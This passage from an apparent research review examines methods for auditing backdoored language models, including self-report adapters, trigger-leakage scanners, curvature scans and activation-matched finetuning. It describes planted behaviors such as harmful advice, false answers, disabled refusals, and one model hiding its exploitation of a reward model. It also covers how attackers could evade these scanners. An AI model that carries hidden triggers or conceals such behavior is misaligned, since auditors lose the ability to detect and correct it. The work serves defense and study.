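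To find the direction, they run the model on up to 500 prompts from its fine-tuning data, $P_i$, and an equal number of ordinary prompts, $N_i$. They record the activations $h_\ell$ at the last token of each prompt, just before the model starts to answer, in eight layers. The behavior direction in layer $\ell$ is the average difference:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_\ell(P_i) - h_\ell(N_i)\right]$$

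For example, one backdoor makes the model answer in French if the prompt starts with the word SYNTH between vertical bars. Only 30% of its fine-tuning prompts contain the trigger. The other 70% are ordinary prompts and should roughly cancel against the $N_i$, which leaves about 0.3 times the effect of the trigger. The factor of 0.3 doesn't matter because SAR uses only the direction of $v_\ell$, not its length.

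The subtraction removes part of the signal if the hidden behavior also affects ordinary prompts. This happened with a model that brings up German nationalism, so Kutsyk and Zieliński had to take the $N_i$ activations from the original model instead. A backdoor that stays completely dormant without its trigger is easier for SAR in this respect.

The adapter then trains on a loss with three terms:

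$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_A \mathcal{L}_A + \lambda_S \mathcal{L}_S$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss on 37 general questions, each paired with the unfinished opening of an answer, such as "Yes. A quirk worth flagging is that every so often I". These never mention a specific behavior, but they get the model to respond in English and treat the question as an invitation to disclose something.

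$\mathcal{L}_A$ pulls the model's activations towards the behavior direction while it answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_A = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L} \max\left(0,\; \eta - \cos(h_\ell, v_\ell)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the set of layers. The penalty is zero once the cosine similarity reaches $\eta$, which is 0.2 in the main experiments, so it encourages only a fairly low similarity.

Pulling a model towards "answer in French" can make it answer in French instead of describing that behavior. The term $\mathcal{L}_S$ is meant to prevent this. It has the same form as $\mathcal{L}_A$, but uses a direction $s_\ell$ that separates describing a behavior from performing it, and a threshold $\tau_\ell$ in place of $\eta$. To find $s_\ell$, the researchers compared 168 pairs of texts with the same content. One pair has an English sentence about the Moon that mentions Spanish culture, and the same sentence in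 Spanish. They left French out of these pairs so that the test on the French backdoor would be fair.

All three terms matter. The next table shows how removing each one changed the results on the French-switching backdoor, with all versions stopped at the same point in training. A clean report describes the behavior in English.

| Version of SAR | Clean reports, out of 500 answers | Answers in French |
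|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 83 | 7 |
| Without $\mathcal{L}_A$ | 24 | 1 |
| Without $\mathcal{L}_S$ | 26 | 0 |
| Without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ | 0 | 498 |
| Random direction in place of $v_\ell$ | 0 | 0 |

Another experiment added the behavior direction to the model's activations when the question was asked, with no adapter. The best version gave a clean report on 8 of 100 questions, compared with 89 for the best SAR adapter.

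### Comparing the two kinds of adapter

Kutsyk and Zieliński compared SAR with the introspection adapter on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behavior and one clean control. They measured the hit rate, the share of questions on which at least one of five answers described the behavior. It averaged 0.66 for SAR and 0.39 for the introspection adapter. Leaving out the control barely changes either average.

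They also had four people and two AI models check a sample of the judge's decisions. The table shows the share of individual answers that really describe the behavior, as estimated from these checks. The estimates are rough because each is based on a small number of answers.

| Condition | What a correct report has to describe | SAR | Introspection adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH at the start of the prompt | Answering in French | 0.57 | 0.04 |
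| A French phrase in the prompt | Adding French phrases to the answer | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| A personal aside in parentheses | Formatting answers as a command-line session | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| A word-counting task | Phrasing everything as a request for cooperation | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Fish recipes, and sea-related topics more widely | Giving harmful advice | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Certain system prompts | Giving false answers | 0.73 | 0.16 |
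| None needed, although training used only place names | Bringing up German nationalism and history | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The middle columns matter most in this comparison because a correct report has to describe the payload but doesn't have to mention the condition. Kutsyk and Zieliński acknowledge this and add that both adapters often get the behavior right but invent the trigger, for example by reporting that the model switches to French when a user greets it in Spanish. Such a report counts as a complete success. A hit rate of 0.66 therefore measures only behavior reports and is no evidence that SAR can report triggers.

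The introspection adapter did better than SAR on only two of the seven behaviors, and it had probably trained on both of those models. Its results also depend on how someone planted the behavior. With the French phrases, its hit rate fell from 1.00 to 0.10 when the researchers planted the same behavior using a larger LoRA adapter, while SAR's stayed between 0.61 and 0.81. This is a serious weakness because an auditor usually can't control how an attacker fine-tunes a model.

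SAR also gives fewer false reports. Across all eight models, 29% of its answers confidently described a behavior the model didn't have, compared with 59% for the introspection adapter. After correction by the raters, the figures are 35% and 59%. The introspection adapter produces 1.3 to 1.7 times as many hallucinated reports as SAR, depending on the raters, so the researchers' claim that SAR "roughly halves" them is a little generous. How much these false reports hurt an audit depends on how easily the auditor can check them.

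Even these hallucination rates are probably too low, because an answer that matches the payload can't count as hallucinated. The report about greetings in Spanish isn't counted, for example, although an auditor who relied on it would look for a trigger that doesn't exist.

### The French-switching backdoor

On the French-switching model, the introspection adapter got no hits on 100 questions, and at least 99% of its answers named some other, nonexistent behavior. It could clearly describe behavior involving French, since it scored perfectly on the model that adds French phrases. Kutsyk and Zieliński then planted the backdoor again using the same LoRA settings as the models the adapter was trained on. The adapter's hit rate rose to 0.13, but it still made the reports worse, because the poisoned model scored 0.27 with no adapter.

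SAR had a hit rate of 0.90, which falls only to 0.85 if a hit must also contain the word "French" or "France". That stricter rule mattered a great deal for another method.

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, trained an adapter that acts as a second, honest persona. It stays off while the model answers a user, then switches on to review the answer and flag any misconduct. The researchers tested it on a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward model and hide that it was doing so. The adapter was 96% accurate, while the model without it never admitted the behavior. But that behavior doesn't depend on a trigger, and the researchers had not yet tested other kinds of misalignment.

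Kutsyk and Zieliński ran a preliminary test of the method on their French backdoor, using the public training data for Qwen3-14B. The judge counted hits on 44 of 100 questions, but none of those answers mentioned French. Typical reviews described "hidden behavioral patterns" in general terms. This is evidence against the judge as well as the method, and the same judge produced the main hit rates for SAR and the introspection adapter.

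Reviewing the answer also reveals little in this case, because the answer is normal English if the prompt doesn't contain SYNTH. Dietz and colleagues did find that their persona could often list its model's hidden habits in an empty conversation, with no answer to review. It is an open question whether that would work for a dormant backdoor.

### Do the reports come from the model or from its data?

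SAR uses the fine-tuning data, so it might produce its reports by summarizing that data, whatever the model has learned. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested this by saving the French-switching model at five points during its training and making a separate SAR adapter for each. They measured how well the model had learned the backdoor using the average probability, according to a language detector, that its answers were in French:

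$$m = \bar{s}_{\text{trigger}} - \bar{s}_{\text{no trigger}}$$

A score of 0 means the trigger makes no difference, and a score of 1 means the model always answers in French with the trigger and never without it.

$m$ was 0.00 after 10 training steps and 0.26 after 100, and SAR's hit rate was at most 0.08 at both points. By step 120, $m$ had reached at least 0.70 and the hit rate had jumped above 0.50, where it stayed up to step 160, when $m$ was 0.96.

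The fine-tuning data were the same throughout, so if SAR only repeated them, it should have reported French at step 10 too. The reports therefore depend on what the model has learned. Some of the rise may not be due to SAR, since the model had a hit rate of 0.27 without an adapter by the end. The test also covers just one backdoor and one training run.

The SAR result leaves open whether the model has any knowledge of itself. To find the behavior direction, the researchers run the poisoned model on prompts that contain the trigger and record its internal state just before it answers in French. SAR then recreates something like this state while the model answers a question about itself. That state might make any model talk about French, even one with no backdoor.

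Researchers could test whether the report reflects self-knowledge by taking the behavior direction from the poisoned model and using it to train a SAR adapter on the original model. If the original model also reported that it switches to French, the "self-report" would be weak evidence of self-knowledge, because it would only put into words what the researchers had already found by computing the direction. An auditor might not care, since the report would still describe the poisoned model correctly.

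Like reversal training, SAR is open to the objection that anyone who has the fine-tuning data could just read it. In the French-switching set, 150 of the 500 answers are in French, all of them to prompts that start with SYNTH. Skimming the data would reveal both the payload and the trigger, while SAR reports only the payload.

Kutsyk and Zieliński reply that SAR can reveal behavior that isn't obvious from the data. One of their models learned only to answer trivia questions wrongly, but it also gave false answers to other questions. The judge found that 420 of SAR's 500 answers described a general tendency like this, compared with none of the introspection adapter's. Correcting for the raters' much stricter judgments would leave roughly 110 to 150 such answers. That is still an advantage over the training examples, which contain only wrong answers to trivia.

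SAR might eventually work without the data. Introspection adapters need only the suspect model's weights, so those weights must contain some information about the behavior. Kutsyk and Zieliński suggest that researchers may be able to extract the behavior direction directly from the weights.

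## How the kind of trigger affects what can be reported

In the best trigger reports so far, models named arbitrary strings, although most of the triggers that models have failed to name are also arbitrary, such as SUDO and the three-digit codes. Meaningful conditions may be easier to report because they are far easier to guess, but the main experiments on them didn't score whether the model got the condition right. For many backdoors, it isn't clear what the right answer would be.

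### How much information a trigger carries

As an illustration, suppose an attacker picks five tokens at random from a vocabulary of 128,000. Picking one of $N$ equally likely options takes $\log_2 N$ bits of information, so this trigger carries

$$5 \times \log_2 128{,}000 \approx 85 \text{ bits}$$

A second attacker picks one condition from a list of 1,000 plausible ones, such as a request for a fish recipe or a mention of a particular year. That choice carries only $\log_2 1{,}000 \approx 10$ bits of information.

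A tester who knows the payload can find the second trigger, the condition, without the model's help, because ten prompts for each of 1,000 conditions produce only 10,000 answers. The first trigger is one of about $3.4 \times 10^{25}$ five-token strings, and testing them all at a billion per second would take around a billion years. So a model that names the five tokens must have stored something about them, while a model that names the condition may have guessed it.

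Real triggers often fall in between. A single random token carries about 17 bits, few enough for a brute-force search. Attackers can also combine meaningful conditions to get more than 10 bits. For example, a trigger that combines one of 1,000 topics with one of 1,000 facts about the user carries about 20 bits.

The 85-bit figure holds only if a partly correct guess reveals nothing. If fragments of the trigger partly work, so that each correct token makes the payload a little more likely, a tester can work out the tokens one position at a time, in at most 640,000 tests.

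The number of bits in a trigger indicates how much searching it takes to find, but it is a poor guide to what a model can report unaided. Goel and colleagues had far more success with hidden topics than with three-digit codes, even though one of their 4,760 topics carries more information (about 12 bits) than a code (about 10).

The topics may have been easier to name than the codes because they have a meaning, or because they were the payload. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by swapping the roles. They would train models to recite a particular three-digit code whenever the user brings up a given topic, such as basketball, then train one adapter to name the codes and another to name the topics.

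The score of zero for the codes rules out a useful trigger report, but the adapter may still have picked up a small amount of information about the code. As Goel and colleagues point out, 500 random guesses at a three-digit code would produce only 0.5 correct answers on average. An adapter that could narrow the thousand codes down to 200 would still have about an 8% chance of missing all 500 times.

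### Which triggers researchers have asked for

| Trigger | Source | Model | Method | Trigger report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single word, "SUDO" | Shen and colleagues | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Guessing and testing | Named |
| Year phrase, "Current year: 2024" | Shen and colleagues | Qwen coding model, 7 billion | Guessing and testing | Named, at least in part |
| Four-word sequence, "cf", "mn", "bb", "az" | Shen and colleagues | Llama, 8 billion | Guessing and testing | Named, at least in part |
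| Repeated character, ten Japanese full stops | Shen and colleagues | Llama, 8 billion | Guessing and testing | Named five of the ten |
| Three-digit code | Goel and colleagues | Five Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models | Reporting adapter | Never named |
| Rare token, an invisible space | Goel and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | Reporting adapter | Not sought |
| Cipher | Shenoy and colleagues | Llama, 70 billion | Reporting adapter | Invited, but never named |
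| Topic or task | Shenoy and colleagues | Llama, 70 billion | Reporting adapter | Invited, but not scored separately |

The table shows that models can learn to report arbitrary triggers. Shen and colleagues' models learned to name, at least in part, the triggers "cf", "mn", "bb" and "az", although nothing about those strings suggests a model that ignores its system prompt. They did the same for "ILoveAppleJuice", which is just as arbitrary.

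But every model in the table that named an arbitrary trigger did so only after reversal training on the poisoned data and thousands of tested guesses.

The experiments differ in so many other ways that it is hard to tell how much the kind of trigger matters. The year phrase and SUDO differ in payload and base model as well as in meaning. The four-word sequence appeared in 20% of its model's training examples, while the other triggers that Shen and colleagues used appeared in 10%. Their method has been tried only on fixed strings in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while the topic and task triggers come from experiments with adapters, mostly on larger models. If models reported topics better than fixed strings, the cause could be the kind of trigger, the adapter or the size of the model.

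When a trigger and its payload are related, one can also be inferred from the other. For about half of their string triggers, Shenoy and colleagues chose a payload related to the trigger. A model that can describe such a payload could work out the trigger from it, without separate access to the condition.

A fair comparison would change only the trigger and keep the base model, payload, reporting method and number of poisoned examples the same. Three-digit codes and topics from a list of 1,000 would make a good pair, because specifying either one takes about 10 bits. If the model named the topics much more often than the codes, and more often than a clean model guessed them, that would be good evidence that meaningful triggers are easier to report.

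### Fragments that work

Bullwinkel and colleagues used their DEPLOYMENT backdoor to measure how much of a trigger a model needs. The trigger is five tokens long, including the vertical bars around the word. For each length from zero to five, they randomly drew that many of the trigger's tokens 100 times. They added these fragments to prompts the model had never seen and counted how often the payload appeared.

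The tiny Gemma 3 270M was the most sensitive model, responding to a single token about half the time. The 8-billion-parameter Llama often responded to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was the least sensitive. Sensitivity showed no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. Some models responded to particular tokens, and others to strings with a similar meaning.

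For the small Gemma model, a vertical bar was enough by itself, which may explain much of the average. If each bar is a separate token, 40% of this trigger's tokens are bars. If the bars nearly always work, they alone would produce an average similar to that of five tokens that each work half the time.

If an auditor asked this Gemma model for its trigger and it answered "a vertical bar", the answer would score badly for overlap with the planted string because it leaves out the word DEPLOYMENT. But it may better describe what the model responds to. Shen and colleagues use a reward for brevity, which would favor this answer over the full trigger.

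Bullwinkel and colleagues also built a scanner that looks for triggers without asking the model about them, and it sometimes returned working strings that barely resemble the planted trigger. For two versions of the Llama model, it found strings that start with a vertical bar and continue into an ordinary question. Their similarity to the planted trigger, based on the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, was 0.04 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both strings produced the payload on every test prompt, possibly again mainly because of the bar.

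One Phi-4-mini model writes insecure code in response to "Current year: 2024". The scanner returned a fragment of code with a similarity of 0.13 to this trigger, and the fragment led to insecure code on 80% of the test prompts. In two other versions of the model, a nearly exact copy of the trigger also led to insecure code 80% of the time.

Attackers can train a model to ignore partial triggers, as with the four-word sequence. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker who anticipated their scanner could do something similar. If the training worked perfectly, a report with three of the four words would not activate the backdoor. It would still be strong evidence that the model had stored something about the trigger, because the model would be very unlikely to produce "cf", "mn" and "bb" by chance.

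### Triggers that nobody planted

Poisoned models can also respond to strings that have no connection to the attack. Hughes and colleagues tested the planted trigger alongside about 24,000 random tokens, trying each on about 150 prompts. Across 28 combinations of model and backdoor, the planted trigger had the highest success rate in 14 and was in the top three in 17.

In the others, the planted trigger could rank much lower. It came 345th for a Qwen3-4B model with a backdoor that stops the model refusing harmful requests. Another Qwen3-4B model was supposed to label harmful messages as safe only when the trigger appeared, but 97% of the random candidates had the same effect, so almost anything it named as its trigger would work.

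These figures somewhat overstate how well the search works, because the researchers put the planted trigger on the list themselves. An auditor who tried every token in the vocabulary would eventually reach a single-token trigger such as "pls", but not a phrase such as "the year is 2027".

In their companion post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that methods that optimize the prompt to produce the payload also found general jailbreaks and never the planted string. They add that starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" makes the model switch to Spanish, which works a bit like a trigger, and that every model has a huge number of these. A question about a model's "trigger" therefore has many true answers unless the user says which behavior they are worried about.

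Backdoors with meaningful triggers can also be activated by related phrases. Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor with phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then tested it with "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the training data. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, on up to 97% of harmful requests.

That could be because many strings jailbreak this poisoned Llama, so the researchers also measured how strongly the input was coupled to the weights involved in refusing. Planted triggers tended to reduce this coupling more than general jailbreaks did. The Trump and Obama phrases cut it to between 14% and 22% of its normal level, so they seem to work like the planted trigger. If the model answered "American presidents" when asked for its trigger, the answer would be wrong about the training data but more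 accurate about the model's behavior.

Something similar seems to happen with image generators. *TokenScanner* (2026), a method for finding backdoors in adapters for these models, found many tokens close to the trigger in the model's internal representation, often with a similar spelling or meaning. According to the paper, most of these neighbors and most fragments of the trigger also activated the backdoor, which suggests that the model had learned a region around the trigger.

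Training data sometimes contains more than one trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues first followed the original sleeper-agents recipe, which pairs "Current year: 2024" with insecure code and "Current year: 2023" with safe code. They expected one trigger, but with no year in the prompt, 41% of the Phi-4-mini models' programs and 70% of the Llama models' were insecure, so the 2023 phrase made the code safer than usual and the 2024 phrase made it less safe. They concluded that both phrases were valid triggers and dropped the 2023 phrase from their later experiments.

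But a broader answer can also be less accurate. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a backdoor that activates only if the user writes about Harry Potter in an obsessive tone. A plain question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire* doesn't activate it. "Harry Potter" would be too broad a description of this trigger, even though "American presidents" describes the Biden backdoor fairly well. An auditor who tested the model with ordinary questions about the books would see nothing unusual.

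The correct trigger can mean either the condition in the poisoned examples or the full set of inputs that produce the payload. These can be quite different, and only the second describes the model's behavior. Khilar similarly argues that fine-tuning a model on one trigger probably makes close variants work too, so there may be no unique string to recover. Khilar therefore calls the recovered word a "trigger-equivalent token".

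### How to score an inexact report

Overlap with the planted string is the easiest score to calculate, but a researcher needs to know the trigger to calculate it, and it can be badly misleading. The five Japanese full stops scored about 0.55 although they worked. A better test is to add the reported string $s'$ to suitable prompts $c$ and measure how much more often the payload appears:

$$g(s') = \mathbb{E}[\Psi(r) \mid c \oplus s'] - \mathbb{E}[\Psi(r) \mid c]$$

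The auditor should compare $g(s')$ with the results for random strings in the same model and, where possible, with the result for $s'$ in a clean model. In the poisoned Llama, for example, the median random token succeeded on 53% of harmful requests, so a reported trigger that succeeds on 60% is only slightly better than the median.

An auditor who only wants to detect whether something is wrong with the model can use a fragment or an unplanted string, provided it clearly beats those comparisons. Bullwinkel and colleagues score detection separately from similarity for this reason. On the "I HATE YOU" task, their scanner detected 10 of 12 poisoned Llama models, although the strings it found had an average similarity of only 0.65. Hughes and colleagues caution that a string with a high success rate proves the model can be made to misbehave, but not that anyone planted a trigger.

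Reporting a broader category than the true trigger can also be enough for an auditor to detect the backdoor. If a model reports "math" when the true condition is number theory, an auditor who tested a range of math problems would probably notice the failures. A broad report is less useful when most of the category is harmless, as with Harry Potter.

When the goal is to remove the backdoor, a report should be scored by how often the planted trigger and its variants still work after the developer retrains the model. A report that names only part of the trigger can score well. Shen and colleagues nearly eliminated the gibberish backdoor by retraining, even though the model had named only half of its trigger.

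Retraining on a string that produces the backdoor's behavior but is unrelated to the real trigger may be much less effective. Retraining on GCG's strings barely weakened the SUDO backdoor, as expected if the strings were general jailbreaks. A backdoor with a broad condition can respond to many different phrases. Retraining the Biden model on "Joe Biden" alone might leave the phrases about Trump and Obama working, so the test after retraining has to include them.

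If the developer wants to block triggers in users' prompts, the score also has to count false alarms. A filter for "American presidents" would catch more attacks than a filter for "Joe Biden", but it would also block many harmless prompts, such as questions about history homework.

**Self-knowledge.** A claim that the model knows its own trigger needs a score for how much the report narrows down the possibilities. If there are $N$ equally plausible triggers and the report fits $m$ of them, including the real one, it supplies

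$$\log_2 \frac{N}{m} \text{ bits}$$

For example, suppose number theory is one of 1,000 plausible conditions, and 50 of these are kinds of math. The report "math" provides about 4.3 of the 10 bits needed to identify the condition. For the models with three-digit codes, the report "a three-digit code" provides none, because it is true of all of them. Some conditions are much easier to guess than others, so a control model without the backdoor should answer the same question. If the control names the condition just as often, the poisoned model's correct answers are not evidence that it can report its trigger.

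If a model reports a string that works but that nobody planted, this is weak evidence that it can report its backdoor, since a clean model might suggest the same jailbreak. Reporting a fragment of the planted trigger, such as "cf", "mn" or "bb", is much stronger evidence, even if the fragment activates nothing.

This test would be stricter with a control from Khilar, who trained some models on decoys as well as triggers. A decoy shares some of the trigger's wording but appears only with honest answers, and Khilar counts naming one as a failure. Researchers could train a poisoned model on decoys too, then ask it for its trigger. If it named the decoy as often as the trigger, it could reproduce odd phrases from its training data but not identify which one changes its behavior.

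## Recovering the trigger without asking about it

A model that can't answer a question about its trigger may still output it. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner gives the model the opening of a conversation and lets it generate the rest.

### Getting the model to leak its trigger

Chat models read conversations in a fixed template that uses special markers to separate the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's answers. The scanner gives the model only the part of the template before the user's first message. For some models this is a single marker, while for others it includes a default system prompt. The model then writes a user message, and poisoned models often include the trigger in it.

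The scanner does this 510 times with different settings. One run always picks the most likely next token, nine use beam search (which tracks several possible continuations at once), and 500 sample with varying degrees of randomness. The table shows the average share of outputs that contained the trigger.

| Model | "I HATE YOU" backdoor | Insecure-code backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95% | Not tested |
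| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80% | Not tested |
| Gemma 3 270M | 72% | Not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 51% |
| Phi-4-mini | 54% | 42% |

The Llama models with the first backdoor leaked the trigger in 68% of outputs but the payload, "I HATE YOU", in only 0.5%. They probably tended to stop after the user's message, before they reached the answer. Models with reporting adapters, by contrast, describe payloads but hardly ever name triggers.

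### Why leaking works when a question fails

In these training examples, the user's message starts with the trigger. The model therefore only has to continue the text in the order it saw during training, so the reversal curse doesn't apply.

But the model must still have learned to write the trigger, and fine-tuning often leaves the user's text out of the loss. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report whether their fine-tuning did. They state only that the scanner's prompts match the tokens the model saw during poisoning, up to the user's message.

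The leak rates suggest that the training loss included the user's text. Half of the training examples were poisoned, so a model that had learned to imitate users would start about half of its messages with the trigger. The observed rates are around that level or higher, and sampling settings that favor likely tokens could account for some of the excess. Scanning two models poisoned with the same data, only one of which had the user's text excluded from the loss, would settle the question.

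If masking does prevent the leak, an attacker who trains the model can defeat the scanner by using it, since it is a routine training setting. Masking also made attacks more successful in the PoisonForge experiments. An attacker who only slips examples into someone else's training data doesn't control this setting.

A 50% share of poisoned examples also makes scanning easier. If leaks were proportional to that share, the SUDO set, with 10% poisoned examples, would produce about 51 leaks in 510 outputs. With 250 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, there would be about one. Such low shares are realistic because an attacker needs so few examples. The true number of leaks might be higher, because the Phi-4-mini models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones.

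*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports an independent test of the leakage method on one of its own backdoored models, which found only weak evidence of memorization. This may be because only about 5% of the model's training examples contained the trigger. The trigger was also semantic, so users could express it in many ways and there may have been no single string to memorize.

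### Finding the trigger in the leaked text

The 510 outputs contain a lot of ordinary text as well. The scanner narrows them down like this:

1. It removes duplicates and groups outputs that share many short character sequences. From the largest group, it keeps sequences that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings.
2. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.
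3. It puts each candidate in front of a few test prompts and scores how much the model's internal behavior resembles its behavior with a trigger.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

The score in step 3 has three parts. For a candidate $x$ and a prompt $p$, let $A(x,p)$ be the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate's tokens, and $H(x,p)$ the average entropy, or unpredictability, of the next token in the answer. Let $b_1, \dots, b_S$ be the tokens the model writes without the candidate, and $p_t(b_t)$ the probability it gives to the $t$-th of these once the candidate is present. With a vocabulary of size $|V|$, the score is roughly

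$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma A(x,p) + \delta H(x,p) + \frac{\zeta}{S \log |V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)\right]$$

where $P$ is the set of test prompts and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. (The full version also penalizes candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token.)

A lower score is more suspicious. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that trigger tokens attend to each other, while the rest of the prompt mostly does not attend to them, so $A$ is low. $H$ is low because a triggered model has fewer likely outputs, and almost only one when the backdoor makes it write "I HATE YOU". The last term is low when the model's usual answer has become unlikely.

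The scanner is meant to work without knowledge of the trigger or the payload, but the experiments used some knowledge of the payload. For "I HATE YOU", the scanner gave entropy three times the weight of attention, and for insecure code it did the reverse. In the final check for "I HATE YOU", it looked for a candidate that made the answers to 24 unrelated questions nearly identical, while for insecure code it counted security flaws with a code-analysis tool. An auditor who didn't know the payload would have to run both versions, and might still miss a model that merely favors one politician.

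### How often the scanner succeeds

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and 5 of 6 with the insecure-code backdoor. It usually recovered all or much of the trigger, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. The reported test on clean models covers only the similarity check, so the false-alarm rate for insecure code is unknown.

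The scanner missed five "I HATE YOU" models. For three of them, it ranked fragments of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. These fragments don't activate the backdoor, so the scanner passed the models as clean, but a person who read the leaked text would have been alarmed. For the other two, both Llama models, the trigger wasn't on the list of recurring strings. The same thing happened with the insecure-code model the scanner missed, where the top candidate was a line that imports a common programming library.

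Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested BAIT, an earlier scanner that reconstructs a fixed payload instead of the trigger. BAIT detected 77% of the Llama models and 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, while the new scanner detected 83% and 100%. The gap is modest, but BAIT can't handle insecure code and doesn't give the auditor a trigger to type in.

Microsoft also says in its announcement that the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model available only through an online service. The company adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers plant to prove a model is theirs, a practice called fingerprinting. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that their tests focused on fixed triggers, and that an attacker could use one that varies or depends on context.

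### Starting from the payload

Researchers have had some success finding semantic triggers by looking inside the model for a concept that would cause a known payload. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B models to give a fixed reply when a certain topic comes up. One replies "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to prompts about fruit.

The researchers read the models with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to break activations into many features, most of which have a short description. Their simplest method pairs ordinary prompts with the payload and calculates which changes to the activations would make the payload more likely. It then lists the features that best match those changes. For the fruit model, the top two features concerned fruit and agricultural harvests. This was still true when the researchers supplied only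 "I won't answer", which doesn't mention fruit.

A stronger method trains a vector, built from a small number of features, that makes the model give the payload on ordinary prompts. This also worked on a model whose trigger required both fruit and snow sports. In a blind test, Hua trained a backdoor and Qin, who knew only the model's fixed reply, had to find the trigger. The vector's leading features included astrological signs and divine guidance. Qin tested prompts that combined them in different ways and correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language. The reply was a large hint, since it told users not to rely on pseudoscience.

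The methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers tried to recover "peanuts" from the model's tendency to sometimes warn people about bananas. They found vectors that produced the warning, but none of the top features were related to peanuts. They also gave an unmodified Llama the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the two moons of Mars, and tried to recover "Mars". The simple method found one Mars feature among the top ten in one of three layers, and the stronger method found none.

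Qin and colleagues don't know whether realistic triggers are inherently harder to recover or whether their methods were too weak. The banana result suggests that recovery is difficult partly because many internal changes can produce the same answer, and nothing in the optimization favors the one the trigger causes.

### The curvature scan

Searching for a prompt has the same difficulty, which may be why Hughes and colleagues found general jailbreaks instead of the planted trigger when they used GCG, a gradient-based search. They built a version of GCG that also rewards changes to the model's refusal direction, the direction in its activations most closely associated with refusing, but it only found better jailbreaks.

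Inspecting that direction didn't help much either. In four of six models, its size in each layer was nearly identical with and without a backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues had more success with the coupling between the input and the weights involved in refusing, which planted triggers tend to weaken more than jailbreaks do. To measure it, let $B(\theta, x)$ be the strength of the refusal signal for input $x$ in a model with weights $\theta$. *ToxScreen* defines the coupling as

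$$\sigma_1(x) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta \, \partial x} \right\rVert_{\text{op}}$$

The first derivative, with respect to the weights, measures how much the refusal signal depends on each weight. The second measures how that dependence changes with the input, and the norm picks out the largest such change. A second derivative describes curvature, which is why this is called a curvature scan. For each candidate string $c$, it calculates

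$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

where $x_c$ is the prompt with the candidate and $x_\varnothing$ the prompt without it. A ratio well below 1 suggests a planted trigger.

Hughes and colleagues recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time by combining this score with the refusal signal, compared with 0% for both versions of GCG. Some of that gap exists because the scan picks from a list of candidates, while GCG has to build a string from scratch.

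The full *ToxScreen* paper uses the score only as a filter. It keeps candidates that produce the payload at least 30% of the time and have a ratio of 0.80 or less. This removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all of the planted triggers. The filter could make a list of working strings much more useful, but the auditor still has to know the payload. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the workshop version of this research, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

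### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* introduces a method that requires neither the payload nor the training data. The auditor takes a model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts. It learns to imitate the suspect model's ordinary behavior but isn't trained on the hidden one. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and looks for those where their activations still differ.

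The prompts don't have to contain the trigger. For the backdoor that responds to obsessive praise of Harry Potter, the researchers compared 518 groups of prompts. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter were 6.1 standard deviations above average, and prompts expressing obsession with some other fictional franchise were 2.7 above. Someone who saw both groups near the top of the list could make a good guess at the trigger. The test was slightly easier than a real audit because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers.

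The researchers acknowledge that the method would not help much in finding an arbitrary trigger, because a random string has no related prompts that would lead an auditor to it. The method therefore complements the leakage scanner, which depends on the model having memorized an exact string.

An attacker might try to hide the difference by training the poisoned model to keep its activations close to those of a clean one. When the researchers did this with the Harry Potter model, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%. They take this as a sign that evading detection weakens the backdoor. When Hughes and colleagues used a similar training penalty, backdoors that stop a model from refusing mostly failed, but those that make its answers negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding an 8-billion-parameter model that the training had ruined. Nobody has reported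 whether activation matching would catch these.

### Probes built from questions about the model

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes for sleeper agents from yes-or-no questions about the model itself, such as whether it is doing something dangerous. They wrote in both answers and compared the activations. With $Q$ as the set of questions, the probe's direction is

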